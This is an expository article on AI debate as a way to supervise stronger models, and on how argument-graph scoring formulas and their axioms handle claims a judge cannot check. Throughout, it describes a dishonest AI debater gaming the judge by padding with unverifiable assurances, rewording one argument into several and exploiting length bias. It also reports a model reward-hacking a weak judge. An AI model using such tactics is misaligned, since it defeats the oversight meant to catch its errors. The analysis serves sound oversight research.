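# Axioms for scoring debates between AI systems when the judge cannot verify every claim

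## How AI debate works and what it means to score a transcript

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, decides which side is right. The judge can verify only some of the debaters' claims. The hope is that the debaters make up for this by attacking each other's mistakes, since recognising a mistake that someone has pointed out takes much less skill than finding it unaided.

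Usually the judge decides a debate by reading its transcript. The alternative is to redraw the transcript as a graph of supporting and attacking arguments and compute the result with a fixed formula. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of AI that studies such graphs, have written down axioms, or conditions that a sensible formula should satisfy.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. They started from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge attempts at others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. For still other tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaws are too subtle. A second AI system could point out those flaws, but its criticisms may be just as hard to judge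 and may have flaws of their own. Letting the systems keep responding to each other's criticisms leads naturally to a debate.

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, then the judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, leaving out other considerations such as beaches and average temperatures. If both sides have played well, that one line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

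For debate to favour the truth, it has to be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this their central claim and said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They offered a mathematical analogy in which Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime, rather than count all the primes in the range.

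They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This result depends heavily on the rule that debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

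Debate has since become a way of training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Results elsewhere are less consistent, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

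### What the judge can check

The claims that a judge can check tend to be small and local, such as a pixel, a quotation whose source the judge can see, a short calculation, or one step of logic. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a judge can check a step of logic even if it contains words they don't understand. If both debaters accept that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, then a judge who doesn't know any of these terms can still see that the object is unique.

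Computer code supplies more cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles while a second model said whether it agreed. The useful objections gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program fails, or a place where the proposed rule for a puzzle does not fit the grid. Having something to test did not guarantee that the judge would test it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's ability to sort right answers from wrong ones. In the other two it made no difference, and there the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They took the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. (In those two pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the experiment cannot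 separate the two explanations.)

Judges cannot check claims that rest on expert judgement. An engineer who says that a joint "looks underdesigned" may be right for reasons that no one could explain in a short exchange. This was one of Irving and colleagues' worries, since people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise. Long derivations are a related problem, because every step may look fine in isolation while the whole is wrong. In the extreme case, called an obfuscated argument, neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate the false step. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that judges notice an inconsistency more easily than a gap in their own knowledge of the field. They tested debate on expert-level questions where two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges reached 49.2%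 accuracy, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

A judge can either ignore claims it cannot check or give them partial weight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that ignores them. It accepts an answer based only on the checks the answer has passed, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. This limits the risk of accepting false claims, but it also discards every honest expert judgement that nobody can reduce to a check. If the judge gives such claims partial weight instead, someone has to decide how to combine the weights.

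Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. In their design a debater wins by refuting a single point, which works badly when a case rests on several pieces of weak evidence. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only for overconfidence. They added that debate works perfectly with many lines of evidence if these combine by some simple operation like addition, but they did not know whether it would work in general. A scoring formula is a proposal for what that operation should be.

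### Reading the whole or computing the result

Most debate experiments let the judge decide how to weigh the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people recorded whether they believed a claim about COVID-19 and how confident they were. They then followed three rounds of argument between two models that cited sources, asked either side questions, and recorded their belief again with a written reason. This is holistic judging, in which the judge considers the whole transcript and gives a verdict without computing it. The written reason may not describe what led to the verdict, and nobody can rerun the judgement with one argument removed to check.

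Holistic judges also respond to things other than the arguments. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge favoured length, so the critic's objections grew longer until the critic was winning on almost every problem. They had to impose a word limit (150 words at most), and they think players will probably exploit the judge by default if nothing restrains them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found a similar weakness in human readers. They rewrote one side of debates about detective stories with devices such as jargon, extra length and fallacies, and verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one language model, so the figure describes devices selected to work, but a debater trained to win would select such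 devices too.

Computing the verdict separates the work into parts that an outsider can inspect. The vocabulary is small:

- The **argument graph** shows the arguments of a debate as points and joins them with arrows that mark support or attack.
- The **root claim** is the statement on which the debate turns, and the other arguments bear on it directly or through one another.
- An argument's **base score** is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the argument is worth by itself, before anyone counts its supporters and attackers.
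- Its **strength** is the number from 0 to 1 that results once they have been counted.
- A **gradual semantics** is the formula that gets from the base scores and the arrows to the strengths.
- The **verdict** is the decision on the root claim: true if its strength is at least 0.5, otherwise false.

The calculation is deterministic and works inwards from the edge of the graph, where arguments with no supporters or attackers keep their base scores. For any other argument, the formula described in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) moves the base score up towards 1 or down towards 0, depending on the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers.

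Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score, and a formula combines these into a score for the claim. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model wrote a supporting argument scored 0.85 (the works were controversial) and an attacking argument scored 0.70 (precise historical records were not available). The formula gave the claim 0.75, so the system classified it as true. The model answered "false" both when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step. Anyone who disagrees with the 0.75 can see what produced it, change a base score and recompute.

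The cut-off at 0.5 is a convention. Freedman and colleagues say they chose it because it suited the task and did not tune it. *MArgE* (2025), a successor that pools arguments from several language models, uses the same rule. A newer system by Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), fixes the root claim's base score at a neutral 0.5 and returns "uncertain" when the claim's strength stays close to that value. In both Freedman systems, one trusted program writes the arguments for and against the claim, whereas in AI debate the arguments come from two opponents with a stake in the result, at least one of whom may be lying.

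*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking the arguments in a debate, using six language models as judges. In the holistic method, each model read the debate and ranked its arguments from best to worst. In the other, each model only scored how strongly one argument attacked another, pair by pair, and a formula turned those scores into a ranking. The rank correlation between models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was about 0.31 to 0.34 for holistic rankings and about 0.62 for computed ones. For example, the holistic judges ranked an argument for requiring warrants before police searches anywhere from 5th to 20th, while the formula ranked it first for five models and second for the sixth. Holistic judges still agreed less when the ranking criterion was explained to them, and their agreement fell to 0.06 in multi-turn debates.

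That makes the judges more consistent, but it does not show that they are more accurate, because six judges who put similar numbers into one formula will get similar answers, right or wrong. Misra and colleagues state that their scores measure how well an argument survives the attacks present in the graph, not whether it is true or persuasive.

### A bridge, one good objection and many weak assurances

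In an invented example, two AI systems debate the root claim "this bridge design meets the load standard". The claim is false because the design calculation leaves out the wind load, but the judge does not know this. The root claim starts at a base score of 0.5.

The honest debater attacks the claim with one argument, that the calculation omits wind load. The judge can check the list of loads and see that wind is missing, so the argument gets a base score of 0.8. The dishonest debater, whose job is to defend the false answer, has no argument as good, so it offers assurances that the steel grade is conservative by trade standards, that similar spans have performed well, and that the deck geometry spreads loads favourably. The judge can't check any of these, but each sounds mildly relevant and gets a base score of 0.3. The dishonest debater can add as many such assurances as the rules allow,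 a tactic known as padding.

Whether padding works depends on the formula. If the formula added up the scores on each side, three assurances worth 0.3 each would put the dishonest debater ahead, 0.9 to 0.8. If it counted only the strongest argument on each side, the dishonest debater would lose 0.3 to 0.8, no matter how many such assurances it added. But that formula would also misjudge some honest debates, because several independent pieces of modest evidence can together outweigh one strong objection.

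Axioms let us argue about choices like this one without going through formulas case by case. An axiom might require that a new attacker never makes a claim stronger, or that a new supporter of any strength always makes it a little stronger. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, call such conditions principles, and others call them properties. The conference version of that work describes their use as "judging and comparing semantics". The dishonest debater in the bridge case is relying on the second of these axioms, harmless as it sounds. So one question is which axioms still look sensible when a debater is trying to exploit them. The other is whether people weigh arguments the way the axioms require. If they do not, a computed verdict and a human one will differ even over the same graph, and somebody will have to decide which to trust.

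An axiom constrains only how a formula's strengths respond to base scores and arrows, whatever those are, so neither question is about whether the arguments are true. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Evaluation of Arguments from Support Relations*, which covers graphs that contain only support, deliberately leaves the origin of the arguments and their weights "unspecified". Suppose the dishonest debater persuades the scorer to give 0.9 to a false statement that wind load appears in an appendix, and the honest debater's objection drops to 0.2 as a result. A formula can then satisfy every axiom on the list and still pass the bridge.

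## Turning a transcript into a graph with starting scores

A scoring formula works on a graph, but a debate produces only text. Somebody has to cut the text into arguments, decide which arguments support or attack which, set how much each link counts, and give every argument a base score. Researchers call turning text into a graph "argument mining". A person, the judge model or the debaters can do it. Debaters know best what they meant, but they also gain the most from a graph that favors their side. On Kialo, a website for structured debates, users mark each claim they add as "PRO" or "CON", and moderators tidy up the result.

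How much a mistake matters depends on the formula. DF-QuAD is a common choice, and systems of the kind Freedman and colleagues built use it, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) describes. It takes the strengths of a claim's supporters, s₁ to sₙ, and combines them into a single number:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number A in the same way. If S is larger than A, the claim's base score w goes up by (1 − w) × (S − A). Otherwise it goes down by w × (A − S).

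### Cutting the text into arguments

Language models are good at finding the arguments in a text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that computes argument strengths from raw debate text. A fine-tuned language model tags each argument. Against human annotation it reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean that it found every argument and tagged nothing else. Alfano and colleagues then ran the pipeline on ten debates they had created, each with about 320 words and ten arguments. These debates are probably much tidier than those two systems trained to win would produce.

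A tagger can also place its tags sensibly and still count one argument several times. In one of the ten debates, a speaker called John defends a carbon tax by saying that the money isn't lost but repurposed, that the revenues can go into renewable energy, and that the tax therefore pays for the thing that will lower energy costs. The pipeline treats these as three arguments. A reader could well call them one, and John introduces the second with "We have clearly stated that". A language model gave each a base score of 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, the three supporters together contribute 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, instead of the 0.8 they would contribute as one. A debater can therefore increase an argument's contribution by rewording it, so whoever builds the graph also has to merge restatements.

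### Deciding which argument bears on which

The usual method is to classify arguments in pairs. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, a model labels pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. An argument can support or attack only earlier ones, which halves the number of comparisons and keeps the graph free of loops. Even so, the longest of the three debates has 198 arguments, which make 19,503 pairs. A classifier that wrongly marked 1% of them as linked would add about 195 false links to the graph. The ordering rule also prevents the graph from showing an earlier argument attacking a later one, as happens when a debater answers an objection before the opponent raises it.

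People agree only moderately about links. *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.420 for links within online posts in a first round of annotation, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Annotators struggled most with chains, in which one premise supports another. Agreement rose after the researchers added a step to the procedure, and they blame some of the disagreement on badly structured writing. An AI debate would probably be better written, but it consists largely of chains.

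*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) takes human labels as the ground truth when testing models from Llama to GPT-5.2, but notes that the line between support, attack and neutrality is often a matter of interpretation. This limits what the test can show, because where annotators disagree, a model that matches the official label has matched only one of several reasonable readings. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), by contrast, two annotators rated the system's diagrams from 1 to 3 and accepted readings that differed from the reference diagram. For undercuts, which attack an inference rather than a premise or a conclusion, the average rating was 2.90, and the annotators gave the same rating 88% of the time. So the diagrams are mostly defensible, but if the next step is a formula with a cut-off of 0.5, two defensible diagrams of one debate can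 end up on opposite sides of it.

Links can also carry weights. In the pipeline of Alfano and colleagues, a model gives each pair probabilities of attack, support and no relation, which add up to 1. If attack or support is more likely than the other two combined, the pipeline draws that link and uses the difference as its weight. For example, an attack probability of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The formula then multiplies the attacker's strength by that weight.

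This weight measures how sure the model is that the link exists, not how much the argument matters. Yun and Vesic, in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Bipolar SETAFs*, use link weights for importance instead. In their example, heat is a better reason than rain to cancel a run, so the link from heat gets 0.8 and the link from rain gets 0.5. A graph-builder who confuses the two meanings will give full weight to a trivial objection just because it is clearly an objection.

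Alfano and colleagues had no human labels for the links in their ten debates, so they looked for implausible ones. When they asked the model directly for links, 17.75% of the attacks targeted an argument by the same speaker, and 14.93% of the supports helped the other speaker. With the probability method, these shares fell to 7.17% and 1.08%. The model may have achieved this improvement by relying on the speakers' names instead of the content, since the pipeline includes who said what in its input. In an AI debate the sides are known, so a simple rule could remove every such link, but it would also delete real concessions, which may be the most informative thing a debater says.

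Mistaking support for attack, or the reverse, distorts a claim's score far more than misjudging the weight of a link. In the pipeline's running example, a claim has a base score of 0.7, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. Under another common formula, quadratic energy, the claim ends at 0.71. Halving the weight of both links changes this to 0.70. If the builder misses the supporter, the score falls to 0.51, which is still just "true". If the builder mistakes the supporter for an attacker, the score falls to 0.24.

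### Premises that work only together

Looking at arguments in pairs cannot show whether two premises depend on each other. *CHECKWHY* (2024) gives the standard distinction between convergent and linked arguments. In a convergent argument, each premise is a separate reason for the conclusion, so if one fails, the other still counts. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only when combined. For example, "the steel is strong enough" and "the load list is complete" are linked premises for the claim that a bridge is safe, because neither gives much support without the other.

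Building the graph pair by pair can badly overstate the support for a conclusion. In an invented example, a debater's conclusion needs 20 premises, each of which is 0.9 likely to be true, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A builder who works pair by pair correctly finds that every premise supports the conclusion, but draws them as 20 separate supporters. DF-QuAD then combines them into 1 − 0.1²⁰, which is only 10⁻²⁰ below 1.

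Drawing linked premises as separate supporters also takes away the opponent's best move, which is to bring down the conclusion by refuting one premise. After one refutation, the other 19 would still give a combined support of almost exactly 1, and the opponent would have to refute 19 of the 20 to bring it down to 0.9.

Set-based links are the natural remedy. Yun and Vesic let an arrow start from a set of arguments instead of a single one. A set is as strong as its weakest member, and removing any member cancels the whole link. For the 20 premises this gives 0.9, which is an improvement on almost 1 but nowhere near 0.12. Yun and Vesic say that other ways of combining the members would also fit their framework, and multiplying them gives the right figure for independent premises. Whether the difference matters depends on the opposition. Suppose the root claim starts at 0.5 and faces one objection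 of strength 0.8:

| How the 20 premises enter the graph | Combined support | Root claim under DF-QuAD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate supporters | almost 1 | 0.60 | true |
| One set, weakest member | 0.90 | 0.55 | true |
| One set, product | 0.12 | 0.16 | false |

So to change the verdict in this case, the builder has to both draw the set correctly and choose the right way to combine its members.

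*Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (Spaans, 2021) compares the same two rules as ways of scoring an argument from its premises and inference steps. Of the 13 possible principles it lists for such a rule, multiplication satisfies 12 and fails only the one that requires the weakest-link answer. The weakest-link rule satisfies nine. Among the principles it fails is that adding an uncertain premise should make an argument weaker. This is the failure that should worry a judge, because it lets a debater lengthen a chain without lowering its score, as long as no new step is weaker than the weakest existing one.

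Multiplication assumes that premises are independent, which they rarely are. If all 20 depend on the same survey, they may all be true or all be false, and the true figure is then close to 0.9. Multiplying would lower an honest debater's score for spelling out every step. Spaans also mentions the objection that an argument with uncertain parts is penalized twice, first through a lower base score and again when opponents attack those parts.

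*A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, by Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues, scores each premise separately and then multiplies the scores. One of its examples argues from rising CO2 emissions and rising temperatures to human-caused climate change. The argument has a weight of 0.8, so each of its two premises starts at the square root of 0.8, about 0.89. Each premise's own supporters and attackers then raise or lower its score, and the two resulting scores multiply to 0.88. An older method multiplies the argument's weight by the weights of the statements that back it, and gets 0.43. Both methods treat the premises as joint, but their results fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

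When it uses DF-QuAD, the method of Rago and colleagues again lets a single refutation defeat an argument, because an attack of strength 1 on a premise with no support reduces the whole argument's strength to 0. The method does not penalise length. If an argument has twenty unanswered premises, each starts at the twentieth root of the argument's weight, and their product is that weight. A long argument is therefore penalised only if whoever chose the weight took its length into account.

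Deciding which premises are linked is unreliable. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) calls the distinction often ambiguous in real text and leaves it to a later stage of analysis. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, annotators gave the system's choices 2.85 out of 3 but agreed on the exact rating only 80% of the time, the lowest agreement among the three structural criteria. Treating independent premises as linked is as harmful as the reverse mistake. Three independent witnesses at 0.6 each have a combined score of 0.94 if they are treated as separate supporters, but 0.22 if their scores are multiplied as a linked set. A dishonest debater therefore benefits from having its own premises drawn separately and its opponent's evidence drawn as a set. One safeguard would be to make debaters say, for each premise, whether their conclusion would still have support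 if that premise were false, and to let the opponent challenge the answer.

### Asking people for base scores

*Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (Oren and Yun, 2025) describes two problems with having a person rate each argument from 0 to 1. People struggle to give an exact number, and they confuse how good an argument is by itself with how good it looks after the replies. This confusion leads to counting attacks twice. Suppose an argument deserves 0.8 by itself and faces an attacker of strength 0.5. DF-QuAD reduces its score to 0.4. If the rater has already read the attack and written down 0.4, DF-QuAD halves it again, to 0.2.

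Oren and Yun propose asking people for a range for each argument's strength after the replies, which may be easier than giving base scores. A program then checks whether any set of base scores could produce those strengths. Under one formula for graphs with only attacks, for instance, an attacker at 0.8 or above keeps its target at or below 0.56, whatever the target's base score. Someone who puts the attacker above 0.8 and the target above 0.6 has to revise those ranges, and the program can suggest the smallest correction. Oren and Yun tested the program on random graphs of 4 to 14 arguments, so nobody yet knows whether people give better answers this way.

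A simpler precaution is to collect the scores before the rater sees any replies. However, the judge then loses the help that replies provide, which is the reason for holding a debate. Without the opponent's answer, the judge may not understand what a technical claim means.

### A claim the judge cannot check

Starting scores are hardest to set for claims the judge cannot check, such as the assurances in the bridge debate. There are several ways to set them, and some help a dishonest debater much more than others. For each, the table shows how many independent-looking assurances the dishonest debater needs under DF-QuAD before the verdict becomes "true", with the root claim at 0.5 and the wind-load objection at 0.8, as before.

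| Treatment of an uncheckable assurance | Base score | Assurances needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 until the judge has checked it | 0.05 | 32 |
| The sceptical estimate in the original bridge example | 0.3 | 5 |
| Neutral value | 0.5 | 3 |
| Typical estimate from a prompted model | 0.76 | 2 |
| Top of a preference ranking | 0.9 | 1 |
| Spread from 0 to 1 | no single value | one makes the verdict undecided |

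Giving every unverifiable claim a starting score of 0.5 rewards debaters for making such claims. A strength of 0.5 means "undecided" for the root claim, but a supporting argument has no effect only when its strength is 0. One supporter at 0.5 with no opposition raises the root from 0.5 to 0.75. The outcome also comes to depend on the shape of the graph, because the only remaining differences are how many arguments each side has and where they attach.

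**A model's estimate** should in principle do better, because a model can tell a plausible claim from a silly one, but the prompted scores that Alfano and colleagues collected varied little, averaging 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. In the carbon-tax debate, "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality" scored 0.9, more than the specific claim that the tax raises costs for households and firms. To spread the scores out, Alfano and colleagues adjust each one based on how predictable the claim's wording is, given the text before it. This raises the standard deviation to 0.25 and lowers the vague remark's score to 0.40. They take the wider spread as a sign of more meaningful scores but do not test whether claims with higher scores are more likely to be true.

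That is doubtful, because text that repeats earlier text is easy to predict, and John's "We have clearly stated that" passage rises from 0.8 to a perfect 1. The adjustment also compares each argument with the most and least predictable ones in the debate, so adding one very odd sentence shifts the scores of all the others. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* tests this more directly by comparing several ways of measuring a model's confidence, using each as the source of base scores for claim verification. But the arguments there come from a single model with no stake in the answer, whereas a dishonest debater would look for phrasing that makes the scorer confident.

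**A score near 0 until checked** is the strictest option. The older method that Rago and colleagues compare with theirs has this effect because it gives an argument a strength of 0 unless every premise has support. They call this condition provability and prove that it is incompatible with stability, the condition that an argument without supporters or attackers keeps its base score. In their example, a speaker says that CO2 measurements are unreliable but offers no support. If the statement has a weight of 0.7, stability requires a strength of 0.7 and provability requires 0.

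Rago and colleagues prefer stability because real debates are full of incomplete arguments that are still informative. That is reasonable for analysing a public discussion. When a debater is dishonest, provability looks much better, but only if "support" means something the judge has checked. In Rago and colleagues' framework, a speaker can support a premise by stating it as a fact, and a dishonest debater can do that as often as needed. Provability also gives no weight to claims from honest experts who cannot explain their judgement.

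**A score from stated preferences** doesn't require anyone to supply numbers. In the method from *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a person only ranks the arguments, and can mark one as much better than the next. A function then spaces the scores over a chosen range. The test case is a robot that must choose a pace for feeding a patient. With every argument at 0.5, fast feeding wins by 0.505 to 0.5 under the quadratic energy formula. If the patient ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the scores become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and slow feeding wins by 0.54 to 0.45. The choice of formula still matters. Over 30,000 random rankings and settings, quadratic energy and a formula by Amgoud and Ben-Naim gave the same pace at least 96% of the time, while DF-QuAD matched either of them only 81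 to 85% of the time.

Preferences are the right input for decisions about feeding a patient, where the patient's wishes are what matter. They are much less suitable for a dispute about facts, because a ranking doesn't measure absolute quality. The best argument in a bad list gets the top score, say 0.9, even if it is worthless. A debater can also manipulate the spacing between scores. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, three ranks get scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the debater adds an argument bad enough to form a fourth rank, the scores become 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1, which nearly quadruples the score of the argument that used to be last.

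**A spread of possible values** can represent the judge's uncertainty about a base score. *Belief Function Propagation in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for Kialo, using data with fewer than two votes per claim. Each argument gets several ranges, each with a weight. One argument in the paper's example has a weight of 0.29 on the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.28 on the full range from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance. Taking weighted averages of the lower ends and of the upper ends puts its expected base score between 0.46 and 0.89. Its only attacker's lies between 0.325 and 0.725. The quickest way to calculate the argument's strength from these ranges is to run the formula twice, once with the base scores least favourable to the argument and once with the most favourable. Under quadratic energy, its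 strength lies between 0.30 and 0.80, so it could fall on either side of a 0.5 cut-off.

This shortcut sometimes gives a range that misses part of the exact one, because averaging before applying a nonlinear formula gives a different result from averaging afterwards. The exact method runs every combination of ranges through the formula, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the graph. On 1,632 Kialo arguments for which Thieyre and colleagues could compute both, the shortcut's range failed to cover the exact one in 0.1% of cases under DF-QuAD, 2.4% under quadratic energy and 12.6% under Amgoud and Ben-Naim's exponent-based formula. They also offer an approximation that always covers the exact range but is often wider than necessary.

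In the bridge debate, suppose the judge gives one unverifiable assurance the full range from 0 to 1. The root claim then scores between 0.1, if the assurance is worthless, and 0.6, if it is perfect. Adding a hundred more assurances changes neither bound. The dishonest debater can therefore no longer win by adding claims, but a single one is enough to prevent a clear "false". Thieyre and colleagues also assume that the uncertainties of different arguments are independent, which they consider reasonable for votes from many unrelated users. But a debater's claims all come from the same system with the same motive, and if one is fabricated, the others probably are too.

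### The root claim's own base score

The root claim also needs a base score, which sets the burden of proof. Under DF-QuAD, a root that starts at 0.5 comes out true if its combined support S is at least equal to the combined attack A. If it starts at a lower score w, S must exceed A by at least (0.5 − w) / (1 − w). For a root at 0.2, the required lead is 0.375. A root at 0.8 comes out true unless A exceeds S by more than 0.375.

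The starting score has a large effect in the bridge example. When each assurance is worth 0.3 and the objection is worth 0.8, the dishonest debater needs five assurances if the root starts at 0.5, but only two if it starts at 0.8. If it starts at 0.2, no number is enough, because support would have to reach 1.175 and it cannot exceed 1. A low starting score therefore protects against padding without any change to the formula, as long as the false answer is the one that must be proved. If the dishonest debater is attacking a true claim instead, a low starting score makes their job easier.

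Formulas differ when the root's starting score is 0 or 1. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both let strong support raise a root that starts at 0. Under the exponent-based formula, a root that starts at 0 or 1 stays there whatever anyone argues, so choosing either value decides the debate in advance.

Many systems fix the root's base score at 0.5 to avoid the issue, as Civit and colleagues do for the options their robot chooses between. Even then, the rule for ties places a small burden of proof on one side. If a strict judge gives every unchecked claim 0 and neither side makes a claim the judge can check, the root stays at exactly 0.5. It then counts as true if the cut-off is "at least 0.5" and false if the cut-off is "greater than 0.5", as in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*. The alternative is to let the judge model estimate the root's base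 score, but then the model's prior opinion sets the burden of proof, even on questions that are being debated because nobody trusts that opinion.

A claim's wording matters as much as its base score, because together they determine which side has the burden of proof. With a base score of 0.2, the builders must prove safety if the claim is "this design meets the load standard", but the critics must prove danger if it is "this design fails the load standard". Whoever sets up the debate should fix the wording and the base score together, before either debater speaks.

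## The scoring formulas and the axioms they satisfy

Once someone has fixed the graph and the base scores, the rest is arithmetic. Researchers call a graph with base scores a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, where "bipolar" means that it contains both support and attack. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define it as a list of four things, here in slightly simplified notation:

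Q = ⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, w⟩

X is the set of arguments. R⁻ and R⁺ are sets of ordered pairs, where (b, a) is in R⁻ if b attacks a and in R⁺ if b supports a. The function w gives each argument a its base score w(a). A gradual semantics takes Q as input and returns a function σ that gives each argument a its strength σ(a).

In the bridge debate with a single assurance, the wind-load objection o attacks the root claim r, and the assurance p supports it. So X = {r, o, p}, R⁻ = {(o, r)} and R⁺ = {(p, r)}, and the base scores are w(r) = 0.5, w(o) = 0.8 and w(p) = 0.3. Nobody has answered o or p, so they keep their base scores, and only σ(r) is left to calculate.

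### Aggregation and influence

*Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) showed that the formulas then in the literature all compute an argument's strength in two steps. The aggregation step combines the strengths of the attackers and supporters into a single number E, which is positive if support outweighs attack and negative if attack outweighs support. The influence step then moves the argument's base score up or down by an amount that depends on E, leaving it unchanged if E is 0.

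Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, takes three common formulas apart in this way. For an argument with base score w, supporters of strength s₁ to sₙ and attackers of strength a₁ to aₘ, they are:

| Formula | Aggregation: E | Influence: strength |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₘ) − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ) | w + (1 − w) × E if E ≥ 0; w + w × E if E < 0 |
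| Quadratic energy | (s₁ + … + sₙ) − (a₁ + … + aₘ) | w + (1 − w) × E²/(1 + E²) if E ≥ 0; w − w × E²/(1 + E²) if E < 0 |
| Euler-based | (s₁ + … + sₙ) − (a₁ + … + aₘ) | 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + w × eᴱ) |

DF-QuAD comes from *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues. Its E is the difference S − A between combined support and combined attack, as used earlier. E always lies between −1 and 1, so the influence step can be a simple proportion. For example, an E of −0.5 halves the base score.

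The other two formulas add up the strengths on each side. A sum has no upper limit, so the influence step must flatten out to keep the result between 0 and 1. In quadratic energy, the fraction E²/(1 + E²) is 0.5 when E is 1 and 0.8 when E is 2, and it never reaches 1. It is also almost flat around 0, so a lead of 0.1 moves the base score only about 1% of the way to 0 or 1. The Euler-based formula, which earlier sections called Amgoud and Ben-Naim's exponent-based formula, uses a power of Euler's number e. It cannot lower an argument's strength below the square of its base score, w², however much attack the argument faces. For a root with a base score of 0.5, that limit is 0.25.

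In the bridge debate with one assurance, E is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 under all three formulas, because multiplying and adding give the same answer when each side has only one argument. The three results differ only because of the influence step:

- DF-QuAD gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Quadratic energy gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.
- The Euler-based formula gives 1 − 0.75/(1 + 0.5 × 0.61), or about 0.42.

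Without the assurance, the results would be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.39. So one weak assurance adds 0.15 under DF-QuAD but only about 0.04 under the Euler-based formula. All three formulas return "false" either way.

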